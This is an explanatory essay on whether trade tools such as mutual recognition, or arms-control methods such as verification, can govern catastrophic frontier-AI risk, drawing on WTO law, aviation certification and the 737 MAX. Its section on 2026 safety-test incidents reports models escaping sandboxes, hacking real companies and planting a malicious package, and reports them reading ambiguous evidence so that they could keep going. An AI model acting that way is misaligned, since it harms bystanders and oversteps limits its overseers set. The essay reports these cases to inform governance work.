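# Can trade-style regulatory tools govern catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

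## What trade tools and arms control each ask of states

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments watch them partly because of catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or comparable harm from causes such as AI-aided weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system. Few countries have companies that can build these models, but a bad failure could cause harm almost anywhere. Most states therefore depend on rules and checks that other states apply.

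States have two older ways of handling that kind of dependence. In trade, regulators have worked out when one country can rely on another's rules and tests for products such as appliances and aircraft. In arms control, rival powers accept limits on their weapons and check each other's compliance. Some writers on frontier AI want to govern it with trade methods, some think only arms-control methods will work, and many would combine the two.

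Regulators already face this choice. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and it let only selected organisations use the model. Politico then asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their dealings with Anthropic. Only Germany's agency, the BSI, confirmed that it had opened talks, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was the only European authority with direct access, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* cites the institute's evaluation, which supported Anthropic's account of the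 model's hacking ability.

So a BSI official that spring could read the British testers' conclusions but could not repeat their work. Whether Germany should plan its own defences around the British finding depends on details that a published summary may well leave out: which tests the institute ran, how long it had, whether Anthropic changed the model afterwards, and what the institute held back for security reasons.

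The EU got access later. By September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. British access, meanwhile, had become less certain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A US official said that the firms were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on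 Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). For a few weeks, the US decision had left any government relying on British tests unsure whether it would keep getting evidence from them.

### The trade tools, applied to a kettle

When a factory in one country makes electric kettles for sale in another, both governments want kettles that do not electrocute people or start fires.

Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a rule. For the kettle, a laboratory might measure current leakage, boil it dry to see whether the switch cuts out, and issue a certificate. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the treaty on product rules that binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), defines conformity assessment very broadly as any procedure used, directly or indirectly, to determine that a product meets the relevant requirements.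 Registration and accreditation count as well as laboratory work.

Harmonization means making the rules the same, usually by adopting a common standard. The two countries might agree on how quickly the kettle's switch must cut out. APEDA's *Trade Promotion Mechanisms*, a short guide from India's agency for farm and food exports, describes this as converting two differing standards into one. Even with a shared rule, the importing country may insist on running the test in its own laboratories, so the manufacturer may still face a second test.

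Under equivalence, each country keeps its own rules. Suppose the exporting country requires kettles to have a fast cut-out switch, while the importing country requires a base that can survive prolonged overheating. If the importing regulator concludes that both approaches prevent fires equally well, it can admit kettles that meet only the exporter's rule. The importing government often makes this decision alone and can usually revoke it alone.

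Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each party accepts products, tests or certificates that the other has approved. Under the narrower form, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a kettle against the importing country's rule, and the importing country accepts the certificate, even if the two countries' rules are entirely different. Under the wider form, a kettle that is lawful to sell in one country is generally lawful to sell in the other. An OECD study, *The Contribution of Mutual Recognition to International Regulatory Co-operation*, draws on experience with the narrower form in a 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU, and with the wider form in the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand.

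Agreeing on how to test an AI model is different from trusting another country's results. Britain and Germany could agree word for word on how to test a model for hacking ability, and Germany's BSI would still have no particular reason to believe a British result. To trust the result, it would have to judge whether the testers are competent, whether the developer gave them what they needed, and whether they would report bad news.

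### What WTO law requires, and where it stops

The duties in the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* get weaker as they move from rules to trust, and those on standards are fairly firm. If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, members must use it as a basis for their own mandatory rules, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A safety, environmental or national security rule that follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a challenger can rebut this presumption.

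Members need only give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's different rules as equivalent, and only if they are satisfied that those rules meet the objectives of their own. The duty is somewhat stronger for foreign test results, which members must accept "whenever possible", even when the foreign procedure differs from their own, provided they are satisfied that it gives equivalent assurance. The two governments may first need to consult about whether the foreign laboratories have adequate and enduring competence, and accreditation against international guides counts as evidence that they do. The importing state can still make reasonable spot checks within its territory. The treaty merely encourages members to be willing to negotiate mutual recognition agreements.

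Newer trade deals have not moved far beyond this. The UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 7*, which covers product rules in the trade agreement between Britain and India, repeats the language about positive consideration. It also requires a party that refuses equivalence to give its reasons on request, but the refusal can stand.

All of this guards against regulators being stricter or more repetitive than they need to be. *Facilitating Trade through Regulatory Cooperation*, a study of the WTO's work on product and food rules, presents equivalence and the acceptance of foreign test results as ways to spare traders duplicate requirements. Under the treaty, a member may not test imports more strictly than it needs to for "adequate confidence" that they comply. These provisions don't oblige a member to hold its own producers to a minimum level of safety to protect foreigners. For kettles,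 this gap hardly matters, because the importing country can set whatever safety level it likes and stop any that fall short at the border.

It is also unclear how far the treaty applies to AI models. It covers products but not services, and a model that customers query over the internet from servers in another country looks much more like a service.

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, lets a state set aside its treaty duties to protect its national security. In the text reproduced by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, paragraph (a) frees a state from having to provide any information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b) lets a state take action it considers necessary to protect those interests in relation to nuclear materials, in relation to arms traffic and military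 supplies, or in time of war or other emergency in international relations. According to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, the WTO's agreement on services contains an equivalent of paragraph (b), so classing a model as a service would not avoid the exception.

WTO members have disputed how much freedom the clause gives them. The United States holds that each state judges its own security needs and that WTO panels cannot review that judgement. A panel disagreed in April 2019, in a case that Ukraine brought over Russian limits on the transit of Ukrainian goods. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) records that this was the first WTO ruling to examine Article XXI, and that the panel rejected Russia's claim that the panel had no jurisdiction. Russia still won, and a case note, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, remarks that it was unusual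 for a panel to find no breach. The ruling's reach is limited. Pinchis‐Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis, in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, observe that every WTO dispute on these circumstances has concerned war or emergency.

For frontier AI, the information clause probably matters more than the emergency clause. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* contains an information clause with nearly the same wording. Combined with the rule on foreign test results, it leaves the BSI official with little help from trade law. Britain may withhold the details of its tests on security grounds, and Germany may decide it isn't satisfied without them. Trade law would allow both decisions, but they wouldn't make either country safer.

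### Limits in exchange for limits

Arms control, by contrast, relies on reciprocal obligations, which are limits that each party accepts on its own conduct because the others accept them too. For example, two rivals might each agree to keep no more than a certain number of missiles. Neither would do so alone, and each would stop if it learned that the other had cheated. They therefore need verification, which means gathering evidence that another party is keeping an agreement instead of trusting it to do so.

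Trade regulators also check on each other, through accreditation and spot checks, but they mostly look for incompetence and assume that the foreign regulator wants safe products as much as they do. An arms inspector has to assume that the host may be hiding something. A trade tool requires a state to trust a partner's regulator over goods that enter its market, and the state can close the market again if that trust proves misplaced. Arms control requires a state to give up something it wants at home, based on evidence that its rivals are giving up the same. The state cannot stop the danger at its border, because a rival's missile threatens it from where it is already deployed.

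### The case for each

Tshilidzi Marwala argues for trade tools in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026). He expects developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome to move their work to a laxer one, so that avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. He thinks a single global regulator is unlikely because states will not give up control over something so strategic, but he considers it feasible to make existing systems compatible. Under his proposal, jurisdictions would recognise each other's certification of AI systems that meet strong standards within an accepted technical framework. Governments would agree on which risks are unacceptable and align their laws with international technical standards. To enter a market, developers would need a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained, tested and monitored a model. The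 advantages are that countries without the staff to test frontier models could rely on other countries' tests, small firms would face fewer separate regimes, and no state would have to wait for a treaty between great powers.

The weak point is Marwala's choice of precedents, standard shipping containers and the Basel Accords on bank capital. A shipper gains nothing by secretly using a container of the wrong size, because the crane will not lift it, but a developer saves time by secretly skipping safety testing. Bank capital is the closer parallel because banks profit from holding less of it, and those common rules have needed supervisors with access to the banks' books.

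On arms control, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works treat AI as a source of strategic advantage that no power will give up while its rivals keep pursuing it. One of them, by Stafford and colleagues, models a technology race and finds that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. If that is right, certifying each model would not address the main source of danger, and only a limit that binds the rivals together would. Baker, who studied verification in nuclear treaties, argues that the difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to levels inspectors have managed before, if states prepare early and concentrate on things they can check, such as the chips that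 supply compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the advanced ones. Scharre and Lamberth would limit only specific, well-defined military capabilities that both sides want to restrict and can check.

Hatz also collects serious objections. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private firms lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions do. Once someone releases a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model), controlling chips becomes much less effective, a problem with no exact nuclear equivalent. Boudreaux and colleagues raise a political objection. They argue that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the weapons. They doubt that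 the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI before sharing some idea of what stability would look like.

### Four questions for every case

Which approach suits a given problem depends largely on the answers to four questions.

A faulty kettle harms people in the country whose regulator let it in, so that regulator has strong reason to choose its partners carefully. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, people die in countries that never admitted the model, and safety everywhere may depend mostly on the least careful developer.

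The relying state may be unable to see the evidence about a frontier model. A regulator that doubts a kettle's safety can buy one and boil it dry, but the BSI had no equivalent way to test Mythos in April 2026. Asking for more detail is also risky, because a thorough account of how a model breaks into computer systems is useful to anyone who wants to do the same. Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz reviews, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

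A manufacturer that fakes a certificate saves a little money on each kettle until somebody notices. A state or company that secretly breaks a limit on frontier AI might gain a military or commercial lead that lasts even after others find out. The more a partner could gain by cheating, the less others can rely on its assurances and the more thorough inspections have to be.

Trade tools rely on market-access leverage, the influence that comes from making entry to one's market conditional. A large power with its own AI developers and customers has much less to lose from exclusion than a kettle factory that depends on exports. Some proposals include a stronger sanction. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have participating states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out. That could work against a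 state that needs the chips, but excluding a state that can make its own would mainly end whatever visibility the others had into its laboratories.

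## How catastrophic AI risk differs from the risk of an imported product

A country that refuses to import an unsafe toaster removes most of the danger to its residents, because a toaster can only start a fire where it is used. If the exporting country keeps selling the toaster at home, its own citizens remain at risk, but there is almost no effect on anyone else.

Unlike the risk from an imported product, smoke from a foreign power station reaches people downwind even if their country refuses to buy the electricity. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and a transboundary externality when those people live in another country. Border rules can reduce the smoke only if they change how the foreign power station operates.

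Frontier models can cause harm in both ways, but the catastrophic harms mostly resemble the smoke. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes several routes. Someone can use a model in one country to send phishing emails to people in any other. Terrorists could release a biological or chemical agent far from where a model helped design it. Outsiders might copy a company's model without its permission and run it without a frontier laboratory of their own, because running a trained model takes much less compute than building one. A country that bans the model stops its own firms from using it but remains exposed to all of these harms.

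Harm can also begin before a model becomes a product that an importing government could ban. A developer could lose control of the model during training or internal use, or spies could steal its weights. In 2026, several companies reported small-scale examples of harm at this stage.

### Break-ins during safety tests

Developers test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve hidden data. These exercises are supposed to run in a sealed environment. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such an environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents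 in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry that programmers use to install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials obtained there to get further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one firm's application, then stopped after identifying the firm as real.

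An import ban would not have prevented these attacks. The research model was not intended for general release, according to Axios's *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), so no foreign regulator would have had the chance to examine it. The other models ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic adds for customers, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic believes those filters would have blocked the attacks. A regulator who tested only the commercial version would therefore have examined a safer system than the ones that did the damage. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

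In early August, Meta confirmed a similar break-in. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, as in Anthropic's case. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that the cases at all three companies arose in internal evaluations, not in products customers were using.

Google's case became public next, in September. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with login details found in a public repository. Irregular had run these security tests as well, and told the laboratories concerned in late July, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Google judged that the break-ins did not require public disclosure, as The Irish Times reported in *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked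 three other companies* (2026), and confirmed them the day The Wall Street Journal broke the story. The company said that Gemini stopped once it recognised the targets as real and caused no damage, and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer wants.

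Anthropic had taken a similar view of its own cases in July, when it called them closer to an operational failure. By September, Anthropic (2026) instead thought that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In most replays of the research model's run, the model kept attacking, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. Anthropic also found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. A foreign government relying on Anthropic's account would therefore have had the wrong number of incidents, and too mild an explanation of them, for about six weeks.

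None of these events was close to a catastrophe, and the remedy may be fairly ordinary. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. States could agree on a common standard for isolating such environments, much as they agree on standards for toasters. But the standard would have to apply inside the laboratory, in the developer's home country, and other countries would have to trust that someone there was enforcing it.

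A foreign government can also cause this kind of incident while testing a model for danger. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Weakest links and best shots

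Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. People tend to contribute too little to public goods because they hope others will pay. Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the size of this shortfall depends on how the contributions combine.

Under the summation rule, the amount everybody enjoys is the total of all members' contributions, as when households chip in for a firework display. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution. If each household on a low island maintains the stretch of sea wall in front of its own land, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Under the best-shot rule, the amount everybody enjoys is the largest contribution. If several laboratories look for a vaccine, everyone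 can use the best one, and the other laboratories' efforts add nothing.

Hirshleifer found that underprovision is less severe in weakest-link problems than in summation problems, and more severe in best-shot problems. In a weakest-link problem, an islander who neglects her wall floods herself along with everyone else, so she can't rely on her neighbours' work instead. In a best-shot problem, a laboratory that gives up on the vaccine can still expect to use another laboratory's. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment, and the results strongly confirmed them.

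The economist Scott Barrett applied the scheme to relations between states in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, and a review by Anomaly (2009) sets out his examples. One capable country could build a system to divert an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the disease can spread again from any place that still has it. Protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change fall in between, since they depend on combined effort but can succeed without the smallest emitters. Barrett also covers mutual restraint, meaning agreement on what states ought not to do, and global standards in separate chapters, a division close to the one between arms control and trade tools.

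Frontier AI poses more than one of these problems. A reliable method for keeping a model under control would be a best-shot good if its discoverer published it. Preventing a disaster at a careless laboratory looks more like the sea wall problem.

The ozone case shows that trade measures can sometimes deal with a transboundary harm. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out once enough others had joined. Barrett credits the sanctions with making it expensive to stay out and giving each member confidence that the rest would do their part. Anomaly adds that the chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes, which made compliance easy compared with giving up fossil fuels. A state that holds back from building a more capable AI model has no equally good substitute.

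Trager and colleagues propose using the same tool for AI, through an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies, for their oversight of AI. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also withhold specialised chips from them. These trade sanctions would target how a foreign government regulates its own laboratories, so they could in principle address harms that begin there, provided the country needs the market or the chips.

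### Five jurisdictions, one careless

Some invented numbers show how much the careless party can matter. Suppose that five jurisdictions host frontier developers, and that the annual chance of causing a global catastrophe is 0.1% in each of four careful ones and 5% in the fifth. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.999⁴ × 0.95, or about 94.6%, so the overall risk is about 5.4%.

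| Policy | Each careful jurisdiction | Fifth jurisdiction | Overall yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.1% | 5% | about 5.4% |
| The careful four halve their risk | 0.05% | 5% | about 5.2% |
| The fifth improves | 0.1% | 1% | about 1.4% |

The four jurisdictions could spend heavily to halve their own risk and barely reduce the total. If they refused every model from the fifth jurisdiction, the total would still be 5.4% unless the refusal changed what happened in the laboratories there. Refusing the fifth jurisdiction's toasters, by contrast, would have left the four almost as safe as if the fifth did not exist.

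This is not strictly Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, under which improvements by the careful four would achieve nothing. Here they remove about 0.2 percentage points of risk. Small independent risks roughly add up, so taking 0.2 points off the fifth jurisdiction's risk would help just as much. The fifth matters so much because it has nearly all the removable risk. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, use the term "weaker-link" for goods that lie between a simple sum and a true minimum, where the lowest contribution counts most but the others still count. They think such goods are common in dealings between states.

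Once the fifth jurisdiction reduces its risk to 0.1%, the overall risk is about 0.5%, no jurisdiction is the weakest link, and further progress depends equally on all five. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful because four of the companies in the 2026 incidents had used the same outside firm's tests. One flaw could therefore affect several developers at around the same time.

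### When reassurance is enough

The arithmetic shows where the risk lies, but whether a careless state would agree to change depends on what it gains by being careless.

Suppose two states both host frontier developers. Each can be careful, at a loss of 1 in time and money. If both are careful, each gains safety worth 4 and ends up with 3. If only one is careful, neither gains any safety, and the careful state ends up with -1. A careless state gets 0 whatever the other does.

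| | The other is careful | The other is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Being careful yields** | 3 | −1 |
| **Being careless yields** | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other state is careful. Being careful then yields 3*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, or 4*p* − 1, which is more than 0 whenever *p* is above 25%. If each state expects the other to be careful, both will be careful and have no reason to stop, but if each expects the other to be careless, both will be careless even though they would prefer that both were careful.

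Shared standards and exchanges of test results could be enough here, since they only need to raise each side's confidence in the other above 25%. The two sides also have some reason to believe each other, because a state that secretly plans to be careless gets 0 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by persuading its partner to be careful.

Now suppose that racing ahead while the other holds back brings a military or commercial lead worth 4. Being careless yields 4*p* on average, while being careful still yields 4*p* − 1, so carelessness is better by 1 at every level of trust. Both states therefore race and get 0, when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) writes that when states play it only once, leaving them to decide separately is "fatal to the collective good". Promises also stop being credible, because a state that plans to race now gains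 4 by convincing its partner to hold back.

In an intermediate case, where the lead is worth 2, each side does better by taking care once it is more than 50% confident that the other will too. If the lead is worth 3 or more, no amount of confidence is enough.

Verification can deter cheating when the game has many rounds and a state that detects cheating responds by racing permanently. Suppose each side values next year's payoff at 80% of this year's. A state that cheats gets 4 a year instead of 3 until the other side finds out, and 0 after that. Cheating then leaves it worse off if the other side finds out within six years, and better off if detection takes seven or more. Inspectors therefore only have to catch a violation before the state has gained enough to make cheating worthwhile. With AI, that deadline could be much sooner, especially if the cheating state's lead is permanent and there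 is no later round in which to punish it. How inspectors could detect a hidden training run is a separate technical problem.

States may disagree about which game they are playing because they disagree about the danger. Suppose an uncontested lead is worth 5 and a catastrophe means a loss of 25. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe from careless racing at 4% expects to gain 4 by racing alone, and faces the prisoner's dilemma. A government that puts it at 20% expects to gain 0, and may need only reassurance. On these figures, racing against a careful rival stops being attractive at 8%. Credible shared evidence about the risk could therefore replace some inspections, but only if the evidence turned out to be alarming.

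Anthropic, at least, seems to think reassurance will not be enough for companies. In its September assessment, it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing frontier development. A leading company might also want slower development for commercial reasons, but it would ask for verification only if it expected some rivals to break their promises.

### Who the weakest link is

Eradicating polio requires every country to take part, but an agreement among a few states could cover nearly all the risk of accidents during frontier AI development, because most countries have no company that could cause one. Trager and colleagues expect the number of relevant states to grow, however, as knowledge of how to build advanced systems spreads and more people gain access to trained models. For stolen or misused models, the country that most weakens an agreement could be one with no AI industry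 and a poor record on cybercrime.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that the weakest link may be a leading developer rather than a laggard with sloppy laboratories. That evidence concerns OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which are all American and among the world's leading developers. A letter about Meta's incident from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for tests of frontier models, which means the United States, the leading country, did not yet have them. Capability matters as much as care, because an extremely capable model in a fairly careful laboratory may be more dangerous than a mediocre model in a careless one. These four companies may look worse than others partly because they searched their records or because journalists were watching them, while a developer that keeps poor logs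 would have had little to report.

If the country leading in AI is the one with weak safeguards, the usual direction of pressure in trade reverses. Importing countries would have to persuade the state with the best models and a large home market, and leverage over market access is least effective against such a state. The problem also isn't confined to one country. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that spread across borders, warned in August 2026 that many countries still lack safeguards for developing and releasing advanced models, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

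Many AI harms, like a fire caused by a faulty toaster, occur where the product is used. If a hiring tool discriminates against women, a government can protect most of the affected applicants in its country by banning it. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas to sort those that need international rules from those that don't. It uses four criteria: harm across borders, firms' ability to move to laxer countries, differences in what governments can do, and the value of compatible systems. It finds a strong case for international rules on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that supply compute, and content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from). The case is weaker or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, bias and the distribution of chips.

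Events in the summer of 2026 support the finding on incident monitoring. Anthropic looked for break-ins only because OpenAI had reported its own, and some of Anthropic's had gone unnoticed for months. The mixed result for chips fits less well with arms-control proposals such as Baker's, which rely on chips because inspectors can count them. The result and the proposals are compatible if national governments can keep making most decisions about who gets chips while a treaty tracks only the very large clusters that frontier training requires.

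## Aviation: relying on another country's safety certificates

When an Ethiopian airliner lands in Nairobi, Kenyan officials accept Ethiopia's certificate that the aircraft is fit to fly rather than re-examining the design of its flight controls. Governments rely on each other's certificates every day, even though a single crash can kill hundreds of people. This makes aviation the strongest precedent for applying recognition to a dangerous technology.

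The duty to accept such certificates comes from the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of modern civil aviation. Article 33, reproduced in Sofema Aviation Services' *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention*, requires states to recognise airworthiness certificates and crew licences from an aircraft's state of registration, provided that the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the convention's minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets those standards. This duty is much firmer than the WTO's, which requires members only to give "positive consideration" to each other's product rules. The aviation duty is probably firmer because states also agreed on a common minimum.

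Article 33 deals with individual aircraft. The design also needs approval, normally first from the regulator in the manufacturer's home country. For Boeing, that is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If Boeing wants to sell the aircraft in Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates the FAA's approval, which means deciding how much of the FAA's work to accept and how much to check itself.

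Countries rely on each other's aircraft safety certificates under bilateral agreements. FAA's *AC 21-18* (1982), a circular on the early agreements, describes them as technical agreements, not trade agreements. They let manufacturers avoid repeating the same tests for each importing country, but the aircraft still had to meet that country's safety standards. Over time, aviation authorities checked less of each other's work. In September 2017, the FAA and EASA agreed to accept all of each other's approvals of repair designs and dropped their last restrictions on approvals for certain standard equipment, according to Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017).

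### Auditing the regulators

A country can have excellent aviation rules but nobody competent to enforce them, so ICAO audits its member states' oversight systems and publishes how well each complies. Trager and colleagues describe the system as it stood in 2023. Auditors examine a state's aviation laws, its licensing and how it resolves safety problems, and they can declare a "Significant Safety Concern" if the state seems unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft. ICAO also helps states fix the problems it finds. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train local officials.

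ICAO has no power to stop anyone flying, so national regulators impose the penalties. The FAA runs its own programme to assess whether other countries' oversight meets ICAO standards. If a country falls short, the FAA can prohibit its airlines from operating in the United States. Because the programme assesses countries rather than airlines, a well-run airline can lose its American routes if its home regulator is weak. China and the EU have related policies, so a country that wants its airlines in the biggest markets has to meet at least some of the ICAO standards.

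### The 737 MAX

These audits and penalties mostly target states with weak regulators. But the worst recent failure of recognizing another country's safety certificates began with the US regulator, the FAA, whose judgements other countries had followed for decades.

Boeing's 737 MAX included software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down to keep its handling within the rules as it approached a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. That aircraft's left sensor had read 74.5 degrees while the right one read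 15.3.

EASA, the European regulator, validated the 737 MAX in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), its engineers had concentrated on the new features they knew about, such as the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. Nobody had adequately pointed out to them that MCAS was new or critical. Indonesian investigators later found that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" failure rather than a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, which allowed it to analyse MCAS less rigorously.

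The FAA had not understood MCAS well either. After the crashes, it asked a panel from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities (including China's) and its own staff to review the certification. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees who held FAA authority to approve design changes. Boeing had also failed to brief regulators adequately about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Because EASA had relied on the FAA, which had relied partly on Boeing's own staff, EASA's approval added almost no independent check on MCAS, even though it looked like independent confirmation.

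The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), also identifies a problem with the rules. The 737 dates from the 1960s, and an updated version of an approved aircraft can be certified to older standards in some of the areas that have not changed. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. The panel's chair wrote that, in complex systems, complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

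Europe's regulator, EASA, continued to defer to the FAA after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to revise their instructions to pilots, EASA endorsed the order the same day, and the aircraft kept flying. After the second crash, regulators abroad stopped deferring to the FAA within three days. China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX on 11 March 2019, while American officials were saying there was "no basis" for grounding it, according to Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019). EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe on 12 March. Britain and Australia also acted before the FAA, a break with convention for such old American allies, according to Fortune's *Boeing 737 grounded across world* (2019). Canada banned the aircraft on 13 March, and the FAA grounded it the same day.

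Each state controls its own airspace, so foreign regulators could ground the MAX without American permission or proof that the FAA was wrong. Once they had done so, people in these countries were safe from it.

### What EASA checked, and what it still accepts

EASA then spent more than 20 months on an independent assessment, using information from Boeing and the FAA. Its staff audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, and its pilots flew the aircraft and simulated failures. Some of the simulator results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also looked beyond MCAS and found that damage to one bundle of wires could push the nose down in a similar way, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated.

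When EASA let the MAX return to service in January 2021, about two months after the FAA, it required new software, separated wiring, new pilot training and a test flight without passengers. It also set its own limits, including a ban on a type of high-precision approach, because its simulator tests did not fully support allowing it. Boeing agreed to improve the sensor system on a later version, the MAX 10, and then fit the improvement to MAX aircraft already in service. The FAA did not certify the MAX 10 until 20 October 2026, and its approval triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

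Even in this review, EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests for one failure case, because the pandemic had limited its time on Boeing's simulator. It planned to complete its own tests later.

The two regulators still accept much of each other's work, and they have become fairly explicit about where. In FAA's *Simplified Validation Process for CS/Part 23/27 Low-Risk Products*, which covers smaller aircraft and helicopters, they call each other "competent and mature authorities" and agree to save their effort for innovative and higher-risk projects. The criteria in EASA's *CS23 SEI List* call for a technical review of almost every new design. Piston engines and propellers don't need one unless they involve something unusual, such as a special condition or an exemption from the usual rules. Deference therefore depends on the product as well as the partner, and a frontier model would nearly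 always need a technical review by the second regulator.

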